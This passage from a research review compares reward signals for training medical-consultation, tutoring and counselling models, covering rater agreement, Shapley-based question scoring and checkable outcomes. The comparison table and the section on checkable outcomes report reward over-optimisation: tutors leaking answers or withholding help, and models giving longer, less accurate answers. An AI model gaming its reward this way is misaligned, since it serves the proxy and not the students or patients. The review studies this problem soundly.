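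Researchers who train models to take a medical history therefore use simulated patients. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards its model, DoctorAgent-RL, for reaching the right diagnosis, gathering information and following the consultation's rules. The model improved substantially over its base model on HealthBench, a benchmark it hadn't trained on that also scores communication and seeking context. This suggests that what it learned carried over to other medical conversations. *Doctor-R1* (2025) also trains a model to ask good questions, by scoring each turn on several qualities.

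One question's contribution to a diagnosis is hard to measure because it depends on what the doctor already knows. *ATPO* (2026) describes a method called ProMed, which solves this with the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that averages what a piece of information adds over every order in which the doctor could have learned it. Suppose a doctor has a 20% chance of the right diagnosis at first, 30% after learning only of a fever, 50% after learning only of a stiff neck, and 80% after learning of both. The fever adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so the question about fever gets a score of 20, the average. The question about the neck gets 40 by the same calculation.

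*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) examined how training changes which information a model asks for, when it stops asking and what it does next. It reports that, under some conditions, rewarding intermediate steps worked better than rewarding only the outcome. The researchers used simple simulators with fixed rules, which made the effects easier to separate but left out much of what makes real patients difficult. For example, a patient who is embarrassed or frightened may not give a useful answer to a good question.

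### Counselling, teaching and medicine compared

| | Counselling | Teaching | Medical consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the signal | mostly language models applying experts' principles | raters for LearnLM, otherwise mostly simulated students and judge models | physicians for single replies, simulated patients and judge models for history-taking |
| How far experts agree | from barely above chance to strongly | well on which reply teaches better, hardly at all on which will lead to a right answer | strongly on the criteria that *RubricsTree* kept |
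| Outcome that can be checked | symptoms or behaviour, weeks or months later | a new problem or an exam | the diagnosis in a simulated case |
| Over-optimisation | mannerisms, long replies | leaked answers, long conversations | longer and less accurate answers after training on rubrics |

In teaching, as in counselling, agreement between raters depended on the question they were asked. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), four annotators who had discussed which aspects of teaching mattered most compared replies to students' mistakes. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, or 0.62 on pairs with close or tied scores. Scarlatos and colleagues instead asked two university students to rank replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, and Kendall's tau was only 0.06. The raters' experience also differed between the two studies. Predicting how someone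 will respond may be difficult even in a subject with right answers.

Two experienced teachers compared 300 pairs of conversations for Chang and colleagues, whose reward model agreed with them on 82% of the pairs. The reward model from *MathTutorBench* (2025), which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used as an outside check, agreed on 51%, about the same as guessing. Most of its training signal came from counting desirable features in single replies, so it may judge those better than whole conversations.

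### Does a checkable outcome explain success?

A checkable outcome seems to help most when developers also judge how the conversation reached it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor learned to give solutions away when rewarded only for right answers, and to withhold too much help when rewarded only for approval. The medical projects likewise reward both useful questions and the diagnosis. Expert reviewers preferred LearnLM even though its reward included no measure of learning, so training can produce conversations that experts prefer without a checkable outcome.

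It matters more whether the outcome shows what people can do without help. When a client promises at the end of a session to drink less, the promise is like a right answer that a student gives with the tutor's hints still on the screen. Ordinary simulated clients usually made such promises even to a confrontational counsellor. How much the client drinks a month later is more like an exam result, but it comes too late and depends on too many other things to be used to reward individual replies.

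No published experiment seems to have trained one tutor on teachers' preferences and another on students' unassisted test results, then compared the two tutors in trials with real students. Such an experiment would be much easier to run than the counselling equivalent, because schools already test their students.
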